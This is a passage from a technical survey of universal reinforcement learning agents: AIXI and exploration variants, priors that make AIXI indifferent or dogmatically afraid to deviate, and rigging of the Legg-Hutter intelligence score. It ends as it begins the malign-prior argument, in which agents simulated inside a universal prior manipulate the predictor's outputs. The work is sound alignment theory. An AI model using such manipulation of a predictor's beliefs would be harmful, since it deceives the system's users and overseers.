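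BayesExp, from Lattimore's thesis, extends weak optimality to stochastic environments by adding an exploration rule to AIXI. At every step, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain over its effective horizon, measured as the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between its later posterior and its present one. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), the documentation of a software demonstration of such agents, BayesExp switches to the most informative policy for one effective horizon whenever this quantity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise acts like AIXI. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

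The bursts become rare because the total expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. If the entropy is 10 bits and the threshold is 0.1 bits, the agent expects at most 100 bursts. In the true environment μ, the expected number could be larger by a factor of up to 1/w(μ). The time spent exploring is the number of bursts times their length, and it has to be a vanishing share of the agent's lifetime, so BayesExp requires a horizon that grows more slowly than t. This is also the limit beyond which no deterministic policy can succeed. BayesExp also needs a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter get by raising AIXI's weights 2^(−K(ν)) to a power slightly above 1 and rescaling them.

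Thompson sampling explores without calculating information gain. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for it over one effective horizon, and then draws again. The true environment keeps a positive share of the posterior, so the agent repeatedly draws it or one very like it. Environments that predict too much reward lose weight when the agent acts on them and receives less, while those that predict too little lose weight when the agent acts on a more accurate one. The expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value tends to zero in every environment of any countable class, and the proof needs no condition on the discount function.

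Thompson sampling's optimality guarantee holds only in expectation. Leike and colleagues describe an environment with a home state that gives a reward of 1/2 per step and a two-step trip that gives none. In other environments of the class, the second step of the trip leads to a better reward from some time onwards. In the first environment, an agent that has taken the first step does best to turn back, which has value 0.45 when γ = 0.9. Thompson sampling is committed to the second step, so its value is at most 0.405. It makes such trips infinitely often, so its value repeatedly falls at least 0.045 short of the optimum, and it is not strongly optimal.

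Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward by the standard of its own prior. Suppose one lever always gives 0.999 and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1, while the rest give 0. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever and loses 1 over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling searches for the perfect lever and loses about 500. An asymptotically optimal agent has to search like this, because otherwise it would lose 0.001 per step forever.

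The strongly optimal agent of 2019 is Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Like BayesExp, it seeks information, but it never commits to a whole burst of exploration. It considers expeditions of every length m, each chosen to maximize expected information gain. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected gain and at most 1/(m²(m+1)). The chance of completing a three-step expedition by drawing it at every step is therefore at most (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would drop infinitely often.

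The proof again relies on the amount of information being finite. With probability 1, the information left to gain from expeditions of any given length tends to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring. Unlike AIXI's predictions, Inq's then become accurate for every plan of that length, including plans it rarely follows. Its usual action, the Bayes-optimal one, becomes nearly optimal in the true environment, and its occasional exploration loses less and less reward.

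The argument requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting. Predictions over any fixed number of steps eventually become accurate, but a growing horizon could keep extending past the steps the agent predicts accurately. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They also tested a simplified Inq in small grid worlds with a single source of reward. On a 10-by-10 grid it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling often sampled a reward location beyond its planning range and then moved at random. These tests used a small class of environments and a planning horizon of six steps, so they provide little evidence about the general case.

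Unlike all of these agents, AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, does not maintain an explicit model of the environment. For each possible action, it predicts the total reward it will collect over the next H steps. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability τ it takes a random action. Since it learns the true H-step total only H steps later, it uses N separate predictors in rotation, each of which learns from every Nth step.

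Kim and Lee prove that with suitable settings the gap eventually stays at or below any chosen ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the settings τ = 0.001, H = 66, N = 104 and predictions rounded to a thousandth satisfy their theorem. The up/down construction shows that no deterministic policy can achieve this for any ε below 1/4. AIQI's exploration rate never falls, so it cannot miss important moments forever, however rare they are. But it also never stops losing a little reward, and it may need a very long time, since with two actions and τ = 0.001 it takes three particular unfavored actions in a row about once in eight billion attempts.

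The theorem also has a grain-of-truth condition, meaning that the class of predictors must contain the true distribution of AIQI's own future rewards, which depends on what AIQI predicts. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult them, can satisfy this condition. If another policy generated the history, AIQI learns how well that policy does after each action, and it may fail to find the optimal policy in cases where AIXI would.

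### What follows for programs that can be built

An agent that runs on a real computer is a computable policy, perhaps with a source of random numbers. The second result implies that there is a computable environment where it remains far from optimal forever. Giving the agent more computing power, a better prior or a cleverer exploration rule produces a different program, but that program also has such an environment. Agents with guarantees for all computable environments avoid this problem only because they are not computable.

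Any asymptotic guarantee for a real program must therefore be limited to a narrower class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter's agent becomes computable, given random numbers, if a program can list the environments in the class. Their example is the class of finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. For a finite class of deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent has a stronger guarantee. It makes no random choices and is exactly optimal after some step. It always acts as if it were in whichever environment allows the most reward among those that still fit the history. With 100 environments and γ = 0.9, it falls short of optimal by more than 0.1 on at most 2,303 steps. The up/down construction fails here because a finite class contains only finitely many possible unlocking times.

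A restriction on the class of environments has to exclude those that oppose the agent's policy, and requiring each environment to be finite does not guarantee this. A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many internal states, and an environment with the same number of states can oppose it, as long as the agent cannot observe the environment's states.

Lattimore and Hutter themselves reply that this may matter little in practice. The opposing environment is a single one, about as complex as the policy. If the shortest description of the agent takes a million bits, an environment that contains the agent would typically have a prior weight of around 2^(−1,000,000). The world also does not generally seem adversarial, since weather and chemistry, for example, do not depend on what an agent's program would do next.

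The reply is much weaker where other agents are part of the environment. Lattimore and Hutter note that if the environment is a learning agent, the result could be an arms race of ever greater complexity. An opponent can also exploit an agent without an exact copy of its program. If the opponent correctly predicts the agent's choice between two actions 60% of the time and rewards only the action it didn't predict, the agent's average reward falls to 0.4. The agent can keep its average at 1/2 by choosing at random, but it can't do better if the opponent always rewards the less likely action.

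The reply also does not apply to the up/down environment, which contains no copy of the agent and does not react to its plans. The environment only has to change at a late enough step T. Writing T = 1,000,000 into a program takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, compared with a million bits for a copy of the agent. The situation is an ordinary one in which an activity that used to be useless begins to reward sustained effort. T is chosen in the proof to suit the policy, but a world could have such a T by coincidence. If a deterministic agent makes its last long attempt at step 5,000, it fails in every version of this environment with a later T.

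## Priors that make the agent indifferent or afraid to deviate

In the constructions so far, the agent's policy is given and the environment is chosen to make it fail. Leike and Hutter instead chose the prior. With a suitable universal prior, AIXI can fail from its first step and in a great many environments, including simple ones that most learning algorithms master.

A universal prior leaves room for this because it only has to give every lower semicomputable environment some positive weight. Take any universal mixture ξ and any lower semicomputable environment ρ. For fractions q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 with q + q′ ≤ 1,

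ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is again a universal mixture. Every environment keeps at least q times its old weight, and ρ gains q′. With q = 0.01 and q′ = 0.99, the agent starts out at least 99% sure of ρ, whatever ρ is.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) applies the same trick to machines. It takes a string s of a million random bits and defines a computer that prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the computer runs the remaining bits on an ordinary universal computer. The probability of s rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than 1/2, while every ordinary program becomes one bit longer. For a predictor, that extra bit adds about one error to the bound on any other sequence, but an agent can lose far more.

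### The indifference prior

Suppose that the agent has a lifetime of m steps, so that later rewards count for nothing, and that it has two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary UTM, U, takes a program p and the agent's actions a and outputs percepts. Leike and Hutter define a second machine, U′, which first reads an m-bit string s and then flips the agent's action at every step where s has a 1:

U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s)

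After step m it flips nothing. U′ is universal, because a string of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U.

The mixture ξ′ for this machine comes from feeding it random bits, so each of the 2^m strings s has the same weight. Whatever actions the agent takes, the flipped sequence a xor s runs through every m-bit string exactly once as s varies. Therefore

ξ′(e | a) = 2^(−m) · Σ ξ(e | s)

where the sum runs over all m-bit strings s. The right-hand side does not contain a. Under ξ′, the agent's actions have no influence on its first m percepts, and every policy has the value that random coin flips would have under ξ. All policies are optimal, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

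The agent can't learn to predict s from experience, because the bits of s are independent of one another. In a simple example, the agent sees a simple pattern of bits and earns a reward of 1 for guessing the next one. It learns the pattern, and each reward shows whether the machine flipped the last guess. But past flips don't help it predict the next flip, so both guesses keep an expected reward of about 1/2. The string works like a one-time pad, a cipher that hides each bit of a message by adding a fresh random bit.

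With more than two actions, a cyclic shift replaces the flip. The machine is built for a lifetime of m steps. If the agent lives longer, its later actions matter again and the theorem no longer holds. Leike and Hutter point out that the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor has a similar weakness, since it guarantees nothing about the first m steps if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits.

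### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior also works for agents that live forever. It can keep AIXI following any computable policy π, however poor, by making the agent nearly certain that deviating from π means zero reward forever.

Leike and Hutter define an environment ν with two rules:

- While the agent has taken only the actions that π would take, ν gives percepts with the same probabilities as ξ.
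- From the first step at which the agent takes any other action, ν gives reward 0 and a fixed observation forever.

Because ξ is lower semicomputable and π is computable, ν is lower semicomputable too. For a small ε > 0,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is therefore a universal mixture. Its weights add up to less than 1, which a semimeasure allows.

Now let h be any history in which the agent has followed π. Both ν and ξ give the percepts in h the same probability, written ξ(h), so Bayes' rule yields

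w(ν | h) = ½ξ(h) / (½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

The factor ξ(h) cancels, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1+ε) and the weight of ξ at ε/(1+ε) as long as the agent obeys, whatever it observes.

The theorem says that if V(π, ξ, h) > ε, then the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one under ξ′. The proof compares two values:

- **Obeying.** On the path of π, ν and ξ agree, so following π is worth V(π, ξ, h) under either of them and hence under ξ′. This is more than ε.
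- **Deviating.** Any other action is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Under ξ′ it is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.

In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses among levers ("arms"), each with a fixed average reward. Suppose the left arm gives 0.02 on average, the right arm gives 0.9, and π always pulls left. With ε = 0.01, ν has weight 0.9901 and ξ has weight 0.0099. An agent that expects 0.02 from the left arm stays on it, because it expects at most 0.0099 from any deviation. It therefore gives up 0.88 per step on average.

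Additional observations do not help unless the agent deviates to get them. Suppose a screen shows at every step the reward the right arm would have given. This kind of information was enough to correct the agent that gave up after three tries, but here ν also copies ξ's predictions about the screen. The agent expects a reading of 0.9 under both, so their weights do not change. A single pull of the right arm would show whether ν is correct, because any positive reward rules it out.

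The agent deviates only when staying yields little. If the left arm yields 0.005 and the best plan that starts on the right has value 0.6 under ξ, then deviating is worth 0.0099 · 0.6, or about 0.0059, and the agent deviates. If that plan has value 0.4 under ξ, deviating is worth about 0.004 and the agent stays.

An unlucky history could push the agent's estimate of π's value below ε. But there are only finitely many histories of any given length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them, so a small enough ε makes the agent follow π for the first k steps whatever happens. With γ = 0.99, a prior that does this for the effective horizon of 459 steps brings AIXI's initial value within 0.01 of π's in every environment, even an uncomputable one. A bad enough π therefore gives AIXI close to the lowest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, as measured with an ordinary universal machine.

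For an agent with a finite lifetime, π need not be computable, because a finite table can hold all the actions that matter. So for every policy there is a prior under which AIXI must follow it. A designer might choose π deliberately to keep an agent away from dangerous actions.

### What happens in simple tasks

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can stay forever on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can stay in any loop that yields some reward. It won't leave the loop even if the process is ergodic, so that it could undo every mistake, because its prior gives a lot of weight to a different world in which leaving is fatal.

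In sequence prediction, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy π guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior follows π and averages 1/3, which is worse than the 1/2 it would get by tossing a coin. By on-policy convergence, it comes to predict its own rewards accurately, so it makes two wrong guesses out of three while expecting them to be wrong. With γ = 0.9, following π still has a value of about 0.30 at its lowest point, just before two wrong guesses. This is far above the value its prior assigns to deviating.

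An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction with any universal prior. Leike and Hutter describe it as too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. It succeeds for a reason similar to the one that kept Orseau's agent out of the corridor. If the agent guessed wrongly infinitely often on a computable sequence, its estimates of the value of those guesses would tend to the true value of 0, while its estimate for the other guess would always be at least w(μ). It therefore makes only finitely many errors.

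This escape depends on the task as well as the horizon. In ν, the zero rewards begin with the first deviation. In the bandit, even a one-step agent stays on the left arm, because it values that arm at 0.02 and the alternative at no more than 0.0099.

### Are these machines merely unnatural?

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind both priors should count as unnatural, but it is harder to find a criterion that excludes them.

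One candidate criterion is that a natural machine and the reference machine U should each be able to imitate the other with a short program. For the indifference prior, imitating U takes m bits, so this criterion would exclude that prior for an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps. For the dogmatic prior, imitating U takes only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits when ε = 0.01. One such machine reads seven bits, runs U if they are all 0, and simulates ν otherwise. This gives ξ a weight of 1/128, so the agent expects a deviation to be worth less than 0.008.

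A single extra bit at the start of each program can be enough to keep an agent on a worse arm. If a machine runs U after a 0 and simulates ν after a 1, each gets a weight of 1/2. An agent using this machine's prior stays on an arm that gives a reward of 0.6 when another gives 1, because it expects at most 0.5 from deviating.

In the other direction, U can imitate the dogmatic machine with a program that is a constant number of bits longer than a description of U, π and ε. For a policy as simple as "always pull left", this program is short, so the dogmatic machine passes this half of the test. Müller's computer with the million-bit string fails it because U's program would have to include the whole string.

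The criterion also presupposes a reference machine U, and the dogmatic machine would count as perfectly natural if it were the reference. As Leike and Hutter observe, the criterion only moves the problem to the choice of U.

Müller had tried to avoid a reference machine altogether, based on the idea that unnatural computers are hard for other computers to emulate. After a universal computer reads one random bit of input, it behaves like some other computer. If that computer is also universal, the random walk moves to it and repeats the step. The long-run share of time the walk spends at each computer would measure how natural that computer is. The walk would spend almost no time at the computer with the million-bit string.

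Müller proved that no such long-run distribution exists. The proof uses an infinite chain of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Computer Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into an ordinary universal computer if they are all 0, and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. A walk that starts at M₁ stays on the chain forever with probability ½ · ¾ · ⅞ · …, or about 0.29. Because walks can move along the chain forever, every computer's long-run share is zero.

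Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution, for example sets in which a certain input string resets every computer to the same one. The distribution then depends on that string and that computer. Müller doubts that any other approach could remove the arbitrariness, because strings stand for objects only by convention. Renaming all the objects with a computable one-to-one code leaves the pattern of emulation among the computers unchanged, so that pattern gives no reason to prefer one naming to another.

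Averaging over all machines does not help either, because it replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proved that a weighted average of the Solomonoff priors of all UTMs is again the Solomonoff prior of some UTM, and that every such prior is an average of this kind. The theorem concerns sequences without actions, but its proof only redistributes weights, so it should carry over to environments. The dogmatic mixture would then itself be an average over all machines.

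Two other proposals come from work on prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people agree on one machine as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Individuals could still write programs in their own languages and run them on the common machine through interpreters. For a predictor, an interpreter adds only a constant penalty. For an agent, the interpreter could contain the dogma and would be short if π is simple. The agreement would therefore have to cover the prior the agent actually plans with.

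*Realism about the external world* (2026) claims that only predictions that hold for every universal machine should count. We could not use this standard to choose AIXI's actions, because universal priors never all agree on what it should do first. For any first action, there is a computable policy that begins with it and a dogmatic prior under which that action is the only optimal choice.

The better defense of ordinary machines compares program lengths. Any world μ has a copy in which deviating from the policy π leads to zero reward forever. On an ordinary machine, the program for this copy also has to describe π and the punishment. If this takes 30 more bits, the copy starts with about a billionth of μ's weight. Another copy, in which deviating leads to a reward of 1 forever, needs a program of almost the same length, so the possible gain from deviating roughly offsets the possible loss.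 The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 instead gives the punishing copy a hundred times μ's weight, and nothing about a common programming language suggests such a reversal. This argument is plausible for typical cases but isn't a guarantee, and Orseau's theorem still applies to any choice of machine.

### A forced learning phase

In an online discussion of the theorem, one participant proposed correcting the agent's beliefs through training. Before the agent controls its own actions, an operator chooses them while the agent observes the results and updates its beliefs. In the bandit, the operator pulls the right arm once, the reward of 0.9 rules out ν, and the agent acts on ξ when it takes over. The participant expected all universal priors to lead to the same behavior after a long enough training phase, though an absurd prior might require an extremely long one.

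The method works against the prior in the example but fails against a slightly different one. Suppose the operator plans a learning phase of 10,000 steps, but ν behaves exactly like ξ before step 1,000,000, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only from then on. No action during the learning phase can distinguish this environment from ξ, so its weight remains 1/(1+ε). The agent then takes over and pulls the right arm for 990,000 steps. At step 1,000,000 it switches to the left arm and stays there. As in the up/down environment, specifying the late starting step adds little more than 20 bits to the program's length.

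If the prior is fixed first, a longer phase can help. The prior's weights have a finite sum, so the total weight of punishments that begin after step N tends to zero as N grows. But the required length depends on the prior, and the operator cannot infer it from the agent's behavior, which looks normal until the punishment is due to begin.

Another participant objected that some beliefs are too dangerous to test. A prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours, except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results. No operator would force the agent to try this, so the belief would survive any learning phase. They also argued that an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced. Forced learning would be useful for priors that are flawed in ways an operator can safely correct, but nobody in the discussion had defined this class of priors.

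Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component to the agent can alleviate the problem. BayesExp explores whenever its expected information gain is high enough, so it does not need to know when a punishment might begin. With weights of 0.9901 and 0.0099, the agent's uncertainty between ν and ξ is about 0.08 bits. Once the threshold for exploring has fallen far enough below this, BayesExp deviates from π and discovers whether the punishment is real. It does this even in a world where the punishment is real. Leike and Hutter consider this much exploration excessive, because BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

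### Priors over smaller classes

The dogmatic prior requires neither universality nor Turing machines. Leike and Hutter state that any Bayesian mixture over reactive environments, in which percepts depend on the agent's actions, is vulnerable to such a prior if one can reweight the mixture freely.

Each environment in any class can be paired with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows a policy π but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. If 99% of each environment's prior weight is moved to its twin, the odds between the two stay at 99 to 1 for as long as the agent follows π, because both assign the same probabilities to percepts. The odds between different pairs still change with the data, so an agent in a maze could learn the whole layout visible from its usual route and remain just as afraid to leave it.

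However, a prior can produce this fear only if the class contains the twins. A class of ergodic Markov decision processes has no environment with an inescapable punishment, so no reweighting of it can make the agent afraid in this way. If the effective horizon also grows without bound, the self-optimizing theorem applies, whatever positive weights the prior assigns. But an agent with such a class assumes in advance that there are no traps. That assumption may be wrong when other agents are present, because another player can carry out exactly the punishment found in the twin.

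In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested approximations of Bayesian agents in small mazes and found that ordinary priors can also strongly affect exploration. In a 10-by-10 maze, one tile gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step, while each step on an empty tile subtracted 1 point. One version of the agent knew the layout but not which tile gave the points. The other was uncertain about the contents of every tile. Over 50 runs, both versions effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps, but the second had seen significantly more of the maze and scored higher on average.

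In a 20-by-20 maze with several reward tiles, the agent with the broader uncertainty settled on an inferior tile without finding the best one. No one had designed its prior to discourage exploration. The agents planned only six steps ahead, which may partly explain the result.

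## Optimality measures that any policy can satisfy

Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI is Pareto optimal and has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence if the score uses the agent's own prior. An agent that gets two out of three bits wrong in a prediction task can therefore be optimal in both senses. This is possible because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, and a suitable choice of universal machine puts any deterministic policy near the top of the Legg-Hutter scale.

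### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In a small class of environments, one policy can dominate another, doing better in at least one environment and worse in none. Suppose the class contains only the two lever environments, Open and Shut, and γ = 1/2. A policy that pulls the right lever once and then the left lever forever has value 0.2 in both. Always pulling the left lever has value 0.4 in both, so it dominates the first policy.

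We can add a third environment, which gives reward 1 forever if the first pull is right and 0 forever if it is left. Pulling left from the start is worse there, so it no longer dominates. Leike and Hutter show that, for every policy π and every rival, the class of all computable environments contains an environment where π does better than the rival.

Suppose a rival π′ dominates π. Since π′ is strictly better somewhere, the two policies must disagree after some history that both can produce, at a step where some discount mass remains. Let h be the shortest such history and k the step that follows it. The defending environment μ works like this:

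- Before step k, it outputs the percepts recorded in h, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent's action at step k is the one that π takes after h, every reward from then on is 1.
- If the agent takes any other action at step k, every reward from then on is 0.

Both policies take the same actions and collect the same rewards before step k. From step k on, π gets a reward of 1 at every step and π′ gets 0, so π is ahead by Γ(k)/Γ(1). With γ = 0.9 and a first disagreement at step 5, the lead is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This contradicts the assumption that π′ does at least as well as π in every environment.

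The program for μ contains a finite list of percepts and a single action, so μ is computable even if π is not. μ needs only k + 2 states: one for each step up to k, one for permanent reward and one for permanent punishment. Pareto optimality is therefore also trivial in the much smaller class of finite-state environments whose state the agent cannot observe.

In these classes, no policy dominates any other. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains correct, but an agent that always takes the same action is Pareto optimal too.

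### The Legg-Hutter score

An average can rank policies that dominance cannot, because it lets a gain in one environment outweigh a loss in another. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the score Υ to formalize the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They used the weights 2^(−K(ν)) and limited the total reward in each environment to 1 instead of discounting. Leike and Hutter use discounted values and allow any universal prior. All scores then lie strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment always gives reward 1, another always gives 0, and both have positive weight.

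Legg and Hutter listed objectivity as one of the score's merits, writing that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They also acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, but they expected switching between simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents.

The invariance theorem does limit how much changing the machine can lower an agent's score. If the new machine can imitate the old one with c extra bits, each environment keeps at least 2^(−c) of its old weight, so each agent keeps at least that fraction of its old score. But for c = 10 the fraction is about a thousandth, so the bound allows almost any change in a score between 0 and 1.

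### Rigging the score

Leike and Hutter proved three results about this dependence:

1. For any measure, some version of AIXI scores close to the minimum.
2. For any version of AIXI, some measure gives it a score close to 0 while other policies score close to 1.
3. For any computable policy, some measure puts it close to the maximum.

The first follows from the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI imitate a very bad policy. The second needs only AIXI's first action. Call it α, and let ν be the environment in which α leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. The rigged measure uses the mixture

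ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ

AIXI gets no reward from ν, so its new score is a thousandth of its old one. If it scored 0.7 under ξ, it now scores 0.0007. An agent that always takes another action, β, now scores 0.9994 if it scored 0.4 under ξ. If α and β are the only actions, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin at every step scores about 0.5, roughly 700 times as much as AIXI. No deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

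The machine behind this measure need not look strange. Ten extra bits at the start of each program are enough, much as a few extra bits are enough for the dogmatic prior. The description of ν is very short and, unlike the dogmatic machine, contains no policy.

For the third result, Leike and Hutter use a dogmatic prior under which the best policy copies the chosen one until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. "Do nothing" can then be nearly the most intelligent policy, but the maximum score may be low. If doing nothing has value 0.3 under ξ, the best score under the dogmatic measure is also about 0.3. The first-action trick gives a higher score. If ν rewards a policy's first action and punishes all others, that policy scores at least 0.999. This works for any deterministic policy, computable or not.

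One possible defense is to let agents practice on sample environments before the test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) expected that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score well on any reference machine. Under the rigged measure, almost every sample would be ν, and an AIXI with an ordinary prior would probably learn to avoid α. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never try anything other than α, so practice does not remove the first result.

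### Memorizing AIXI's first actions

AIXI is not computable, but computable policies can get arbitrarily close to its score. Such a policy can use a finite table of AIXI's actions for every possible history in the first k steps, then repeat one fixed action forever. Its value differs from AIXI's by at most the fraction of the total discount weight after step k. With γ = 0.9, a table covering 44 steps is enough to bring the score within 0.01 of AIXI's.

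If there are two possible percepts, this table has 2⁴⁴ − 1 entries, or about 18 trillion. Nobody could compute them all reliably, because AIXI is not computable. But a finite table with the right entries exists, and a program that looks up its actions in the table is a computable policy. The same argument works for every other policy, which is why Leike and Hutter say that the scores of computable policies are dense among all scores.

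After step 44, the table agent learns nothing and follows the same routine in every environment, yet it loses at most 0.01. A discounted score therefore measures almost entirely early performance, and a high score is not evidence that the agent keeps learning. Legg and Hutter's original score has a similar limitation. Because total reward is bounded, the expected reward AIXI collects after step k, averaged over all environments, tends to zero as k grows, so a large enough table again comes arbitrarily close to AIXI's score.

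### A symmetric prior

These results raise the question of which universal machines to allow. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proved that the score needs some constraint on these machines to be unbiased. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proposes requiring them to be symmetric. It allows rewards between −1 and 1 and gives each environment a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if an environment and its mirror image always have the same complexity.

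A machine can be made symmetric by starting every program with one of two keywords, one that runs the program as usual and one that reverses its rewards. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in an environment and its mirror image, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its score is exactly 0, which corresponds to 1/2 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the agent that always takes β can no longer reach 0.9994 by luck.

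A measure that gives each environment and its mirror image equal weight can still be rigged against agents that respond to rewards. Suppose an environment μ opens with a reward of 0.01, so its mirror image, which negates every reward, opens with −0.01. Suppose also that AIXI takes action α after the reward and action β after the punishment. If μ gives a total of −0.9 after α and 0.9 after β, the mirror image gives 0.9 after α and −0.9 after β, so AIXI gets about −0.9 in both. If each environment has a weight of 0.4995, AIXI scores about −0.9, while an agent with the opposite responses scores about 0.9. If AIXI reacts the same way to both openings, the totals can instead depend on its action at a later point where its reactions differ.

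Alexander and Hutter point out that their construction can make any machine symmetric, including a rigged one, given a suitable encoding. They also sketch a symmetry under renaming of actions, which would prevent the first-action trick because α and β would be treated equally. It would not exclude an environment that rewards or punishes an agent for repeating its first action. Young states more generally that a class of machines with desirable properties must not permit arbitrary weightings of universal mixtures.

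Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful. For example, one could measure intelligence at chess by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it means giving up a single scale of intelligence.

### Fixing the machine in advance

If everyone agrees on a machine before testing any agent, nobody can tailor the measure to the result. Legg and Veness built such a test, using a reference machine that runs a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. The test generates random programs, treats each as an environment, and averages an agent's rewards over them. Short programs come up more often, so the test needs no explicit weights. The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the rewards, so an agent that acts at random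 scores 0.

In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the expected order. From worst to best, they were random choice, a simple agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter episodes the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly at first. Episode length can therefore change a ranking even on a fixed machine.

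Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape and swapped the order of observation and reward, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. This is modest evidence that ordinary learning algorithms are less sensitive to the choice of machine than the theorems allow. But these were small changes to a single machine, and Legg and Veness called dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the score.

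With a fixed machine, the score can show that one agent does better than another on a stated distribution of tasks. It can't provide independent evidence for AIXI, which gets the highest score by definition if it uses the same machine. Agreeing on a machine also doesn't show that the weights are right. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as the basis for weighting those environments. This objection applies whichever machine is chosen.

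Another option is to drop the universal machine. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, replaces the Legg-Hutter score with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, because the original is practically uncomputable. The weights are then an explicit choice. Pareto dominance can also become informative again, because one agent may beat another on every task in the list and so rank higher whatever the weights are.

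### What the score does in current work

The score is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026), whose co-authors include Legg, Hutter and Orseau, describes it as "a formal and quantitative definition of machine intelligence". The paper uses the score to place human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and AIXI on a continuum, with AIXI as the endpoint.

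They add that their use of the score is "not literal". They set no numerical threshold for AGI or ASI, and they describe ASI by comparison with people, saying it would at least have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. None of the rigged measures affects this description, because it doesn't depend on a universal machine.

AIXI has the highest score only when the score and the agent use the same prior. Under the first-action measure, it scores lower than a policy that tosses a coin. Genewein and colleagues claim that, as a set of benchmarks broadens towards the full Legg-Hutter score, AIXI must eventually outperform more specialized algorithms that have the same training data. This holds if the benchmark weights approach those in AIXI's prior, but broadening the benchmarks is not enough by itself, because the rigged mixture ξ′ also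 covers every computable environment.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. They consider giving more weight to tasks of human interest, either by excluding other tasks, in which case AIXI would lose many of its guarantees, or by choosing a different universal machine. They suggest that the practical solution may be to train a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The choice of data would then largely determine how tasks are weighted, a role that the choice of machine has in the theory.

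## Agents inside the hypotheses of a universal prior

The dogmatic prior needs a designer who chooses a policy and builds the punishment into the machine. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior may mislead its user even when nobody has rigged the machine. Some short programs describe whole universes in which reasoning agents may evolve. If those agents realize that someone elsewhere makes predictions with a universal prior, they can try to influence the predictions by controlling what their own universe outputs.

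Critics and defenders call a prior with this flaw "malign". The argument is informal, not a theorem. Most of the debate has taken place in online forums. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

### How a short program could contain manipulators

Solomonoff's predictor ignores running time, so a short program that simulates a universe for 10^100 steps before it prints anything useful can have a high weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

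1. A short program specifies simple laws of physics, a starting state and an output channel, which is a rule for reading bits off some part of the universe.
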